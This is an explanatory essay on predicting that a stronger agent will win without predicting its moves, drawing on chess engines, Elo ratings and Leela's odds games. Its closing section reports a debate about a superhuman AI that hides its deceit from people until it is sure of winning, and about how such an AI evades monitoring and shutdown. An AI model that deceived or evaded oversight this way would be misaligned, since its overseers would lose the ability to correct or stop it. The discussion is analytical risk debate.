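# When a Stronger Agent's Success Cannot Be Predicted

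## How one can predict who wins without predicting the moves

An outcome forecast is a prediction that an agent will reach its goal, made without predicting the actions it will take to get there. An agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about some result, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. In the usual example, a casual player facing a leading chess program has no idea what move it will make next but can still be almost certain of losing. Artificial intelligence researchers are interested in such forecasts because they want to reason about systems more capable than themselves, whose individual actions they cannot foresee. A stronger agent is one that reaches its goals in a given domain more often than the agent predicting or opposing it, so the stronger chess player may be the worse driver. The capability gap is how much stronger the agent is in that domain.

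In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines former world chess champion Garry Kasparov playing "Mr. G", a grandmaster who is not in the running for the world title. Yudkowsky doesn't play well enough to tell their skill levels apart. To predict either man's next move, he can only look for the best move he can find himself, so he would make the same guess for both in any given position. The puzzle is what he then believes when he believes that Kasparov is the better player.

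His answer is that the belief concerns the end of the game. Every finished game is a win for Kasparov, a draw or a win for Mr. G, and he assigns extra probability to a win for Kasparov. This prediction is vague because an enormous number of final positions would satisfy it, but it is still a real prediction because an enormous number of others would refute it. The better he thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he shifts, and chess ratings put a number on this.

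In the second example, which has no opponent, a local friend drives a visitor to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The visitor expects from the start to reach the airport, but cannot predict at each junction whether the car will go left, right or straight on. If the friend lived in another part of town, the route would be different, but the visitor would still expect to arrive.

This is an odd way to predict anything. According to Yudkowsky, forecasting the positions of the planets precisely requires starting from where they are now and running a model forward step by step. Some problems allow a shortcut. If a coin starts heads up and somebody turns it over every minute, it will show heads after a hundred minutes, and the same rule gives its face at minute 37. The airport forecast predicts only the last step, and it does not need the starting point.

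One reader who commented on the essay thought Yudkowsky was making too much of this. The reader pointed out that if you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the room's temperature indefinitely without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The temperature is predictable because the thermostat turns the heating on and off as needed to maintain it. This seems right, and it explains most of what was mysterious about the airport case, since the friend chooses turns to suit the traffic in order to reach the airport.

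The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) had described the same kind of prediction a generation earlier in *True Believers*, calling it the intentional strategy. The predictor treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett imagines a contest between an Earthling and a Martian who can calculate the motion of every particle. Both overhear Mrs. Gardner on the telephone, asking someone who is bringing the boss home to dinner within the hour to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after computing many details, including the braking that prevented a collision at a junction five miles away. To the Martian, the Earthling's success looks like magic. Dennett considers it a strength of the method that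 it leaves out such details, because a prediction that doesn't specify the route still holds if the route changes.

### Vinge's Principle

As the thermostat shows, an agent doesn't have to be strong for us to predict the outcome it will bring about. Its strength matters because it keeps us from predicting its actions. The novelist Vernor Vinge met this problem when he proposed a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it. An author cannot work out what a much cleverer character would do.

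*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, generalizes this to the claim that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Suppose you could predict, in any position, the move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated Kasparov at chess in 1997. You could then play those moves yourself and do at least as well as Deep Blue. So if you do not play that well, you cannot predict its moves. The same is true of its programmers, who gave up the ability to foresee its play when they built a machine that played better than they did.

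The claim that people cannot predict Deep Blue's moves applies to people working without machine aid and in a reasonable time. A reader of the Arbital entry objected that a person could, in principle, carry out all of Deep Blue's computations on paper and so predict every move. This is true, but the person would also be playing chess at Deep Blue's level, very slowly, as the argument implies.

The programmers still knew that Deep Blue would choose moves that led towards won positions, so they could say more about where its moves would lead than about the moves themselves. Vingean uncertainty means being unsure of a more capable agent's actions while being confident of their result. As the capability gap widens, people know less about which actions the agent will take and more about the result. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explicitly contrasts this with the view that people can know nothing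 about minds better than their own.

An observer can also partly predict the stronger player's moves. Dennett remarks that only about half a dozen of the many moves available in a typical chess position have any merit, so even a modest player can rule out most legal moves.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

A thought experiment from Arbital shows that confidence about the result cannot simply be the sum of many weak opinions about the moves.

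A forecaster plays Deep Blue and, before each of its turns, writes down a probability for every legal move. Her probabilities can be well calibrated however little chess she knows. If there are 20 legal moves, she can give each of them 5 per cent, and over many such turns the moves she marked "5 per cent" will come up 5 per cent of the time. She then plays a second opponent, RandomBlue, which draws each move at random using the probabilities she would have written down for Deep Blue in that position. She therefore assigns the same probabilities to either opponent's next move in any given position, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

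She also reacts to a surprising move in opposite ways, depending on which opponent plays it. Deep Blue estimates each available move's chance of winning and plays the move with the highest estimate. If it plays a move she thought improbable, it rated that move above every alternative, including the one she thought best, so she has probably underrated the move and her position is worse than she realised. When RandomBlue plays the same move, it has randomly drawn a move she had good reason to think poor, so she expects to win sooner.

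For an ideal reasoner this combination of beliefs would be inconsistent. The probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each taken given the moves before it:

P(game) = P(m₁) × P(m₂ | m₁) × P(m₃ | m₁, m₂) × …

If she follows the same policy for her own moves against both opponents, every possible game has the same probability against Deep Blue as against RandomBlue, because her probabilities for the opponent's moves are identical by construction. The rules of chess determine who has won each finished game, so the probabilities of the games she wins must add up to the same total in both matches.

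No one can do that addition because there are far too many games, and this is why she can hold both forecasts. She lacks what philosophers call logical omniscience, which is knowing everything that follows from one's beliefs. If she had it, she would see which moves lose and stop assigning them probability. RandomBlue, drawing from the improved list, would then begin to play like Deep Blue.

Her probabilities for Deep Blue's moves leave out her general belief that its choice depends on which move wins. Suppose that in some position exactly one of two moves, A or B, wins. She cannot work out which, but thinks it 70 per cent likely to be A. She trusts Deep Blue to find the winning move, so she gives a 70 per cent probability to its playing A, 30 per cent to its playing B, and 100 per cent to its being right. RandomBlue plays A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent of the time regardless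 of which one wins, so its chance of being right is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If winning the game requires ten independent correct choices of this kind, RandomBlue makes them all with probability 0.58¹⁰, about 0.4 per cent. If Deep Blue plays B, she concludes that B was the winning move, but if RandomBlue plays B, she still thinks it 70 per cent likely to be a blunder.

Whether the rule "the more it surprises me, the worse my position" holds therefore depends on where the surprise comes from. Kasparov seems to have misjudged the source of a surprise in his 1997 match against Deep Blue. The machine made a move that some outside analysts thought weak and others thought obliquely strategic. David Auerbach's *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (Nautilus, 2014), which draws on a book by the Deep Blue programmer Feng-Hsiung Hsu, recounts that the programmers eventually traced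 the move to a bug that had stopped the machine from playing the move it had calculated to be best. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* reports one of the designers as saying that the machine moved at random and that Kasparov took this for deeper strategy. For that one move, he was facing something close to RandomBlue.

Kasparov won that game but lost the match, 3.5 to 2.5. Andy Boyd of the University of Houston reports the writer Nate Silver's view that the move badly shook Kasparov's confidence, but adds that nobody will ever fully understand its effect on his play. The programmers fixed the bug before the second game according to The Conversation, but after the fourth according to Auerbach.

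### Games with known best play

Vinge's Principle, as worded, makes an exception for domains simple enough that perfect play is possible. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives the example of tic-tac-toe. A person who knows the basic strategies plays it perfectly, so even the most intelligent opponent can do no better than draw. Anyone who predicts that the opponent will win because it is generally more intelligent will be wrong.

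Yudkowsky adds that this exception holds only while the game stays closed. A program that could turn its own transistors into a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human player would have options that are not on the tic-tac-toe grid. The example is a bit silly, but every game and every computer is part of a much more complicated world. He also warns that unpredictability does not prove an agent is stronger, because an agent can be unpredictable merely by searching where humans search badly.

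### From the chessboard to the world

On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restate the forecast with a current chess program. They write in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* that they could not predict the moves of Stockfish 17 but could easily predict the winner of a match against it. They add in a footnote that the weaker player learns something new about what follows from the rules of chess when such a program makes a surprising move, which is why one can be more confident about the result than about the moves. They then generalise that the smarter an AI acting in the real world is, the harder it is to predict exactly what it does, and the easier it is to predict that it reaches the outcome it was steering toward.

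Predicting that the stronger player will win doesn't require that player to be perfect, only better than its opponent. The online post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes drawn positions that Stockfish evaluates as winning for itself, but its author still expects Stockfish to crush any human.

Moving from chess to the world is a larger step, because the rules of chess supply much of what the forecast depends on. They define winning and involve no randomness. The airport example is closer to ordinary life. Yudkowsky says the passenger must know that the friend wants the passenger to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city. He doesn't mention that the forecast also assumes that nobody is trying to stop the car, a road to the airport is open, there is enough time to drive it, and no accident blocks the way.

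Put together, the stated and the unstated conditions come to five assumptions:

1. The forecaster knows the goal. A friend who secretly wants the passenger to stay another week will drive just as skilfully to somewhere else.
2. The agent can reach the goal from where it starts. No driver, however good, makes a flight that left ten minutes ago.
3. Any opposition is weaker than the agent. The drive has no opponent, and Mr. G is weaker than Kasparov by stipulation.
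4. The agent's actions, and not chance, decide the result.
5. The agent is reliably competent, on this occasion as well as on average. Dennett makes the same reservation about his own strategy, since no one is perfectly rational or proof against fatigue and malfunction.

The forecast depends on all five assumptions. Someone who is 95 per cent sure of each, and whose doubts are independent, can be only about 77 per cent sure that they all hold (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77).

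## Two chess engines of equal strength

A club player watches a game between two chess engines, both far stronger than she is. She cannot predict the first engine's moves, but she expects it to win because it is so much better than her. The same reasoning leads her to expect the second engine to win. At most one engine can win, and their superiority over her does not help her decide which. She needs to know the capability gap between the two engines. In Yudkowsky's example there was such a gap, because Kasparov was better than Mr. G. If the engines are equally strong, she is as unsure of the result as she is of the moves.

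### What a rating gap predicts

Chess players measure the gap with Elo ratings, named after Arpad Elo, who introduced them in the late 1950s. The Harvard statistician Mark Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, describes the scale: 1500 is average, players above 2000 are experts, and those at 2500 or more are usually world class. A win raises a player's rating and a loss lowers it. The forecast for a game depends only on d, the player's rating minus the opponent's:

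expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Lichess, an online chess site, offers an easier way to read the formula. Each player has a "quality" of 10^(rating/400), and the players' expected shares of the available point are proportional to their qualities. A player who leads by 400 rating points has ten times the opponent's quality and so expects 10/11 of the point, or 91 per cent. A player who leads by 800 has a hundred times the opponent's quality and expects 100/101.

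| Rating gap | Expected score per game | Chance of ten straight wins, if no game is a draw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 64% | 1.2% |
| 200 | 76% | 6.4% |
| 400 | 91% | 39% |
| 800 | 99% | 91% |

Two engines with ratings of 3500 each therefore have the same expected score, 50 per cent, as two beginners with ratings of 1000 each.

A win counts as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as zero, so the expected score is the average points per game, not the probability of winning. A player who scores 64 per cent over 100 games may have won 64 and lost 36, or won 28 and drawn 72. Elo's formula does not distinguish between these records.

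The formula's predictions also depend on accurate ratings. *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025), from FIDE, the World Chess Federation, acknowledges that real results had stopped matching the probabilities in FIDE's handbook. In March 2024, FIDE raised standard ratings below 2000, but not higher ones, so that results would match those probabilities again.

Confidence falls quickly when the goal is to win every game in a series. If an engine has a 91 per cent chance of winning each game and the games are independent, its chance of winning ten in a row is 0.91¹⁰, or about 39 per cent. The onlooker should back it in any single game but bet against it winning all ten. The chance is lower still if the 91 per cent is a score that includes draws. An engine that wins 82 games in 100 and draws the other 18 scores 91 per cent, but its chance of ten straight wins is only about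 14 per cent.

Playing more games makes the stronger player more likely to succeed if the goal is only to finish ahead. A player who wins 64 per cent of games and loses the rest has a more than 99 per cent chance of being ahead after 100 games. So an observer needs to know whether the stronger side is trying to win the match or every game before predicting that it will succeed.

### The value of a game

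Elo ratings describe players who make mistakes. When neither player makes mistakes, the result depends on the game itself. Suppose two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. With one or two stones left, the player to move wins at once. With three left, the player to move loses, because either choice leaves the opponent one or two. With four or five left, the player to move can leave three and win. With six left, the player to move loses, because either choice leaves four or five. So if the pile starts with seven stones, the first player takes one and wins, and if it starts with six, the second player wins. When both play perfectly, the winner can be predicted from the number of stones and who moves first.

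The same method works for chess in principle, and the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published an early argument along these lines in 1913. One would label every finished game as a win for White, a win for Black or a draw, then work backwards, assuming that each player always picks the move with the best label for their side. The label that reaches the starting position is the value of the game. Nobody knows this value because chess has far too many positions to label.

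John von Neumann proved a more general result, the minimax theorem, in 1928. It applies to two-player zero-sum games, contests in which one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, as long as each side has a finite number of strategies. Chess qualifies, since the players always share one point. Suppose the first player looks for the strategy whose worst possible result is as good as it can be. This gives the first player a floor, an average result that no opponent can push any lower. The second player can likewise find a ceiling on what the first player gets. The floor obviously cannot be above the ceiling, and von Neumann proved that they are equal:

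highest floor the first player can secure = lowest ceiling the second player can impose = value of the game

Sometimes a player has to randomise to secure the value. Anyone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors will lose to an opponent who notices, but a player who picks each option with equal probability breaks even on average against any opponent. Chess players don't need to randomise because both can see the whole board. Two strategies that secure the value form an equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. The guarantee does not carry over to games with three or more players.

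If chess is a draw under perfect play, two perfect engines will draw every game, even though each tries to win. The forecast "it will get what it wants" then rests on a second false assumption, that the agent can reach its goal from where it starts. Neither engine can win unless the other makes a mistake.

### Stronger players draw more often

Most experts think that chess is a draw with best play. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that supports this view, though it was designed to compare variants of the rules. The program, AlphaZero, had learned by self-play (training on games against copies of itself). It then played itself under the ordinary rules, 10,000 times at one second per move and 1,000 times at one minute per move, with opening moves chosen partly at random so that the games would differ. Both sides were the same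 program, so they were equal except that White moved first. White scored 51.8 per cent in the fast games and 50.8 per cent in the slow ones, and the proportion of draws rose with the extra thinking time.

One would expect this if the starting position is a draw and longer searches remove mistakes. It isn't proof, because two copies of the same program are likely to miss the same things. If White had a winning plan that AlphaZero never searched, the games could have looked much the same.

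Stronger human players also draw more often. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that 75 per cent of the games in the first world championship match, in 1886, had a winner, compared with fewer than 25 per cent of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches. The column attributes the difference to modern players' skill, as they make far fewer mistakes. In *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025), Glickman analysed 19,453 games between masters and found that, for a given rating difference, a draw was more likely when the two players' average rating was higher.

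He built a model that includes this effect. Each player has a strength θ, and for two equal players, leaving aside who has White, the model simplifies to

P(draw) = D / (2 + D), where D = e^(β₀ + β₁θ)

Each player wins with probability 1 / (2 + D). The constant β₀ sets how common draws are in general, and β₁ sets how quickly they become more common as the players get stronger. When D is 2, half the games are draws and each player wins a quarter. When D is 38, 95 per cent are draws and each player wins 2.5 per cent. Each player's expected score is 50 per cent in both cases. An onlooker who knows that two players are equal and very strong still cannot say which will win, but she can be much more confident of a draw than if she knew only that they were equal.

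Correspondence chess is the clearest case outside the laboratory. Players may take weeks over a move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) generally lets them consult engines. Glickman reports that about 95 per cent of games between its top players end in draws, because an advantage is very hard to get when both sides make near-optimal moves. The federation's old Elo-based ratings stagnated as a result, and it asked him to design a replacement. The final of its 34th world championship began in December 2024. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026) states that 54 per cent of the games had finished by August 2026, all of them drawn. The final draw rate may be lower, since the unfinished games could include those in which a player has winning chances.

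In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards (2023), a recent champion, describes how hard it is to win at this level. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with twelve more wins than losses. Edwards won the 32nd with two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. When he checked his older games with modern engines, he found serious mistakes in almost all of them, which suggests that his earlier wins had depended on his opponents' mistakes.

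In one game of that final, against Sergey Osipov, Edwards planned to make his opponent advance a pawn, step by step, to a square where it would be a liability. By his count, the first advance took 37 moves. He believed he could force the next one too, but only by playing more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a player to claim a draw after fifty such moves. His plan might have won under slightly different rules, but he tried something else, and the game ended in a draw on move 119.

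### Why organisers choose the openings

The main competition for engines is the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), which ends each season with a long match between the two best. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists every final that Stockfish has won. Five of these 100-game matches show how much the results have changed:

| Season | Runner-up | Stockfish wins | Draws | Stockfish losses | Score |
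|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (2018–19) | Leela Chess Zero | 10 | 81 | 9 | 50.5–49.5 |
| 20 (2020–21) | Leela Chess Zero | 14 | 78 | 8 | 53–47 |
| 23 (2022) | Leela Chess Zero | 27 | 63 | 10 | 58.5–41.5 |
| 28 (2025) | Leela Chess Zero | 36 | 43 | 21 | 57.5–42.5 |
| 29 (2026) | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 | 59–41 |

The two engines in the Season 14 final were about as evenly matched as engines in a real match get. Stockfish won by one point, with 10 wins and 9 losses in the 19 decisive games, a split that 19 tosses of a fair coin would often produce. Knowing that both engines could beat any human would not have helped anyone predict the winner.

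The number of draws in the later finals fell from 81 to 36 as the engines improved, probably because the organisers choose the opening moves, so the fall doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that stronger players draw more. According to a report on Season 23 on the African Chess Confederation's website, engines had become so good that only heavily biased openings could separate them. Each game starts from a position that clearly favours one side, and the engines play each opening twice, swapping sides for the second game. Correspondence players may also be starting to use such openings. In Jouni Uski's forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws*, one contributor points to an experimental high-level tournament that uses them.

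If an opening's bias is too strong, followers of the event call it "busted". Whichever engine has the favoured side wins, so the two games cancel out. The onlooker could predict both winners without knowing anything about the engines, just as she could predict the winner of the stones game from the size of the pile. Because these wins don't show which engine is better, the number of wins in recent finals is a poor guide to the capability gap.

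The score over both sides of each opening is a better guide. By Elo's formula, Stockfish's 59 per cent in Season 29 corresponds to a gap of about 63 points, although this applies to the organisers' openings and might well be smaller in ordinary chess. An edge of that size makes little difference in one game but adds up over a hundred. Stockfish has won twelve seasons in a row, so predicting that it would win again has been reliable. Predictions over shorter stretches are less so. Chessdom reports that halfway through the league that chose the Season 28 finalists, Stockfish led by only one point and an engine called Integral was level with Leela. Stockfish and Leela then pulled ahead and met in the final as usual.

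### What the onlooker can still predict

If two equal engines start from the normal position, the onlooker's best forecast is a draw. In a draw, neither engine achieves its goal of winning, so a prediction that either would succeed is wrong. If the organisers have imposed an opening, she should find out which side it favours. The position can also matter in other ways, because a rating averages over many positions. *Chess AI* (2021) compared Stockfish and Leela, which choose their moves by very different methods, on a famous composed endgame called Plaskett's Puzzle, and Stockfish did better. One puzzle is weak evidence of overall strength, but engines with identical ratings could still differ in this way on a given position.

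She can also expect very few blunders. Neither engine is likely to leave its queen where the other can take it for nothing, though she cannot say what it will do with the queen instead. This assumes the programs are working properly. In game 43 of the Season 28 final, according to My TCEC Experience's *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025), Leela shuffled its pieces for a long time in a position that was a draw with best play, then lost because its clock ran out, probably through a bug in its time management.

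The original forecast applies again if the onlooker plays one of the engines herself. If her rating is 1500 and each engine's is 3500 on the same scale, the formula gives her an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10⁵), or about one point in every 100,000 games. Nobody could check that figure by playing, and her best chance of scoring is probably a crash or a power cut. She can be almost certain of losing to either engine, even though she has no idea which of them would beat the other.

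## A stronger chess player who starts with fewer pieces

When we predict that an agent will succeed, we assume it can reach its goal from where it starts. An odds game makes the goal harder to reach by a known amount. The stronger player removes one or more of their own pieces before the first move, while the opponent keeps a full set. "Knight odds" means playing without a knight, and "queen odds" without the queen. By the usual count, a pawn is worth one point, a knight or bishop three, a rook five and a queen nine, so each side normally starts with 39 points, not counting the king.

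Chess players use odds to make lopsided games interesting, but odds also measure how much material offsets a given difference in skill. If a player who normally loses almost every game scores 50 per cent with an extra knight, the knight has made up for the whole difference.

### An amateur with an extra queen

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tested how many pieces Stockfish 14 would have to start without before he could beat it. He estimates his own FIDE rating at about 1100 and gives Stockfish's as 3549. Elo's formula puts his chance of winning with equal pieces at roughly one in 1.3 million. He removed the pieces in Lichess's board editor and played against the site's strongest setting, which gave Stockfish one second per move.

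| Stockfish starts without | His lead in points | Games | His results |
|---|---|---|---|
| a queen | 30% | 10 | one loss, a win rate of about 90% |
| two bishops | 18% | 4 described | two wins, two losses |
| a rook | 14% | about 50 | one win, about 2% |
| a knight | 8% | a few | lost every game |

At queen odds, he tried to leave nothing unprotected and to exchange pieces whenever he could. He began with 39 points against 30. Once both sides had exchanged all their knights and bishops, he had 27 against 18, so his lead grew from 30 per cent to 50 per cent and Stockfish had fewer pieces left for setting traps. The extra rook helped him much less, because a rook starts in the corner and does little until late in the game, and by then Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference.

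He ran the experiment to answer an argument by Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that there was no point in discussing the details because the amateur cannot expect to win. titotal answers that the amateur can expect to win with an extra queen. He thinks there is always some imbalance of resources that no amount of intelligence can overcome.

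### Why Stockfish is a poor test

titotal also quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman on what a knight is worth in games between people. Kaufman, rated about 2400, broke even at knight odds with students rated about 1800, so for them the knight was worth 600 rating points. He guesses that an 1800 player could give a knight to a 1400, and a 1400 to an 1100. Among average eight-year-olds he puts its value at perhaps 50 points, because weak players so often give a piece back by mistake.

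By this estimate, a knight is worth about 300 rating points to a player of titotal's strength. Two bishops should be worth more, but against Stockfish they seem to have made up for a gap of about 2,450 points. Four games are too few to establish that figure, and he may have thought for longer than in the games that determined his rating. Even so, the discrepancy is so large that Stockfish was probably playing far below its rating.

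Developers tune chess engines for even games, and games between good players never produce a full board with one queen missing. Odds chess is in effect a different domain, so a rating earned in ordinary chess is a poor guide to the capability gap between players at odds. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, says that before 2023 even the top engines could not consistently beat players rated above 2000 at odds.

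### An engine that expects mistakes

Ordinary chess engines look for the move that is best against perfect replies. This is sound in an even position because it secures the best guaranteed result. But when the position is lost, every move loses against perfect replies, so the engine tends to pick the one that loses most slowly.

Suppose the engine can choose between two moves. Move A sets a trap. The engine's chance of winning is 1 per cent if the opponent finds the one correct reply, and 60 per cent if the opponent makes the natural mistake. After move B the chance is 3 per cent whatever the opponent does. B is better against an opponent who replies perfectly. But if the opponent falls for the trap one time in ten, A gives the engine a 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60%, or about 7 per cent, chance of winning. A is the better choice against anyone who falls for the trap more than about one time in thirty.

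Joshi built this idea into the search of Leela Chess Zero, the engine that finished second to Stockfish in several of the finals above. Leela examines possible continuations one at a time and returns more often to moves that look good for the side making them. Given enough time, it finds the correct reply to its own trap, concentrates on that reply and discards the trap. Joshi's version, called search-contempt, stops refining the opponent's choices after a set number of visits. If it has examined the mistake 30 times and the correct reply 10 times by then, the rest of the search assumes the opponent will err three times in four. It keeps refining its own moves.

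He tested both methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search, wins | Search-contempt, wins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, the engine won less often when it searched more positions beyond a certain point. The best limit was lower for larger handicaps, at around 800 positions for queen odds, 10,000 for rook odds and 20,000 for knight odds.

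Leela's developers had already trained its neural network further on knight-odds games against an engine that imitates strong human play, according to Leela Chess Zero's *A New Era for Odds Games* (2024). Two matches with grandmasters of almost identical rating suggest how much this helped. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that David Navara played the ordinary network at knight odds in March 2024. In the games where each player had three minutes plus two seconds a move, Navara won four, drew one and lost one. Awonder Liang played the specialised network that December and, at the same speed, won none, drew four and lost six.

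Contributors to a computer chess forum have argued over whether these engines are good only at tricking people. One thought their methods would probably work less well against other engines. Kaufman, who runs the odds programs on his home computers, disagreed in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025). He argued that much of their skill lies in avoiding exchanges, and that it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4 against any opponent. titotal applies the same arithmetic to the player who is ahead. Kaufman added that the odds programs are far better than any normal engine at odds play against programs trained on human games. He thinks they are also better against traditional engines, but by less.

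### Results against masters and grandmasters

Most of the published results come from Kaufman, who has a stake in the project, although the games are public. Outside reports confirm two of the results. The Spectator Australia's *Man and machine* (2025) gives the same 14–2 score for Hikaru Nakamura's defeat at knight odds, when he was second in the world rankings. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, a Vietnamese news report, confirms that Joel Benjamin, a former US champion, won his slow match. Kaufman described that match in the thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025), where he also reported Fabiano Caruana's games and the one-minute games at queen odds. The information on the Jerusalem tournament comes from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025).

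| Date | Human side | Leela gives | Human's time | Games | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2025 | Benjamin | knight | 60 min + 30 s a move | 8 | 44% |
| Jan 2025 | Caruana | knight | 3 min + 2 s | 9 | 94% |
| May 2025 | Nakamura | knight | 3 min + 2 s | 16 | 88% |
| mid-2025 | Nakamura | rook | 3 min + 2 s | 14 | 68% |
| Feb–Dec 2025 | grandmasters in the world top 50 | rook | mostly 3 min + 2 s | 59 | 75% |
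| Nov 2025 | Jerusalem players, average rating 2166 | rook | 90 min + 30 s | 31 | 71% |
| Nov 2024–Jan 2025 | players above 3000 on Lichess's one-minute scale | queen | 1 min | 446 | 81% |

Benjamin won two games, lost one and drew five. That score probably understates how good his positions were, because according to VnExpress he accepted a draw by repetition in several games that he might have won.

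In Jerusalem the players competed for prize money under conditions meant to rule out cheating. They won five of their 31 games at rook odds. In each win, the player's accuracy as measured by Lichess was at least 97 per cent, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent. Leela rarely won because an opponent made an obvious blunder. It kept the position so complicated that its opponents eventually overlooked something, and one serious error was enough to make the game close.

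These results change what we can conclude from titotal's games. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that a person now needs nearly the strength of an International Master, the title below grandmaster, to break even at queen odds in blitz games, which last a few minutes. A player rated 1100 would have almost no chance at that speed.

His general claim still holds, since a large enough handicap defeats even the specialised engine. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had played perhaps fifteen ordinary games in their life. They describe beating Leela, after about nine attempts, when it started without its bishops and knights. Once Leela was down to a couple of pieces, the player could check every possible reply before moving.

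### Gap, handicap and time

Someone who knows only that a superhuman engine will start without a knight against a grandmaster cannot predict who will win. Caruana, then second in the world, scored half a point from nine games with three minutes on his clock. Benjamin, whose rating was much lower, won his match with an hour on his clock. The engine, Leela, moves within a second or two in either case, so the human gets almost all the benefit of the extra time.

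Nakamura played both matches at the same time control but with different handicaps. His score rose from 12.5 per cent with an extra knight to 32 per cent with an extra rook, even though Leela ran on better hardware in the second match. He had expected a bigger difference. Kaufman's explanation is that the familiar point values describe endgames. At the start of the game, he values a knight at about 3 pawns, a bishop at 3.5, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8. These values would also explain why titotal found a rook so much less useful than two bishops, which by the usual count are worth only one point more.

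A public challenge from March 2026, in which Leela gave up its queen in return for one knight, shows the effect of the opponent's strength. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to finish ahead over thirty consecutive games. After 300 games at three minutes or the equivalent, Leela had scored more than 86 per cent against the strongest entrants, so Kaufman allowed an extra second per move. Masters and grandmasters then played over 400 more games. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the best blitz players in the world, came out ahead, by 20 to 14. Felix Xie was next best, scoring 25 to 32.

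Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so an extra second per move added over a minute to a three-minute allowance. Leela's performance fell by more than 100 rating points at this slower speed. Some of that drop may be due to the players' practice, since most of the slower games came after they had played the engine at the faster speed.

Longer games make a much larger difference. At rook odds, Leela performed like a 2909 player in blitz and like a 2321 player in the slower games in Jerusalem. Kaufman concludes that slow play lowers its performance rating by about 600 points, more than the 500 or so he would expect in ordinary chess, and that odds therefore make time more important. The comparison is unreliable because the opponents were so different. Leela tends to perform better against stronger players, who turn down early draws, and it performed at 2417 against the titled players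 in Jerusalem. Using that figure, the difference from blitz is about 490 points, no more than he would expect in ordinary chess.

For slow games, Kaufman estimates that Leela would be evenly matched with a 2400 player at rook odds and a 2600 player at knight odds. In *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, he suggests that a time control of ten minutes plus five seconds a move would be about fair for Nakamura at knight odds. These estimates will soon be out of date if the engine keeps improving.

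### Intelligence against resources outside chess

titotal concedes that his games say very little about how large an advantage people would need in a conflict with a superhuman AI. Secret information, new technology and betrayal would all favour the more intelligent side. He puts his hope in the size of the imbalance. If people discovered a hostile AI early, it might face the world's combined militaries while still depending on humans for its electricity and servers. He adds that people might also defeat it with the help of a less intelligent AI that they could control.

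His readers objected to the word "early". One replied that detecting deceit is itself a contest of intelligence, and that a superintelligence would not let anyone know there was a fight until it had made sure of winning. This can't happen in chess, because both players see the whole board and the game starts with the handicap in place. A player who could delay the game until they had secretly acquired another queen would not have to play at queen odds. Another reader counted the AI's knowledge and speed as resources, which would make the starting position less lopsided than a count of soldiers and weapons suggests.

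But an agent can also fail at hiding. It has to escape notice with whatever it has at the start, and while it waits, people may improve their monitoring or switch it off for unrelated reasons. Its success depends on how well it hides, how closely people are watching and how long it must wait. Much of the disagreement is about who would be ahead when open conflict began, and odds games cannot settle that because the players agree on the starting position beforehand.

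The Leela results are a reason to distrust anyone's guess about how much of an advantage is enough. According to Leela Chess Zero, nobody imagined when the project began that an engine would beat grandmasters by wide margins at rook odds. But Leela learned to overcome these handicaps by playing many games against an imitation of its opponents, where losing did no harm. An agent in a real conflict might have no comparable way to practice.

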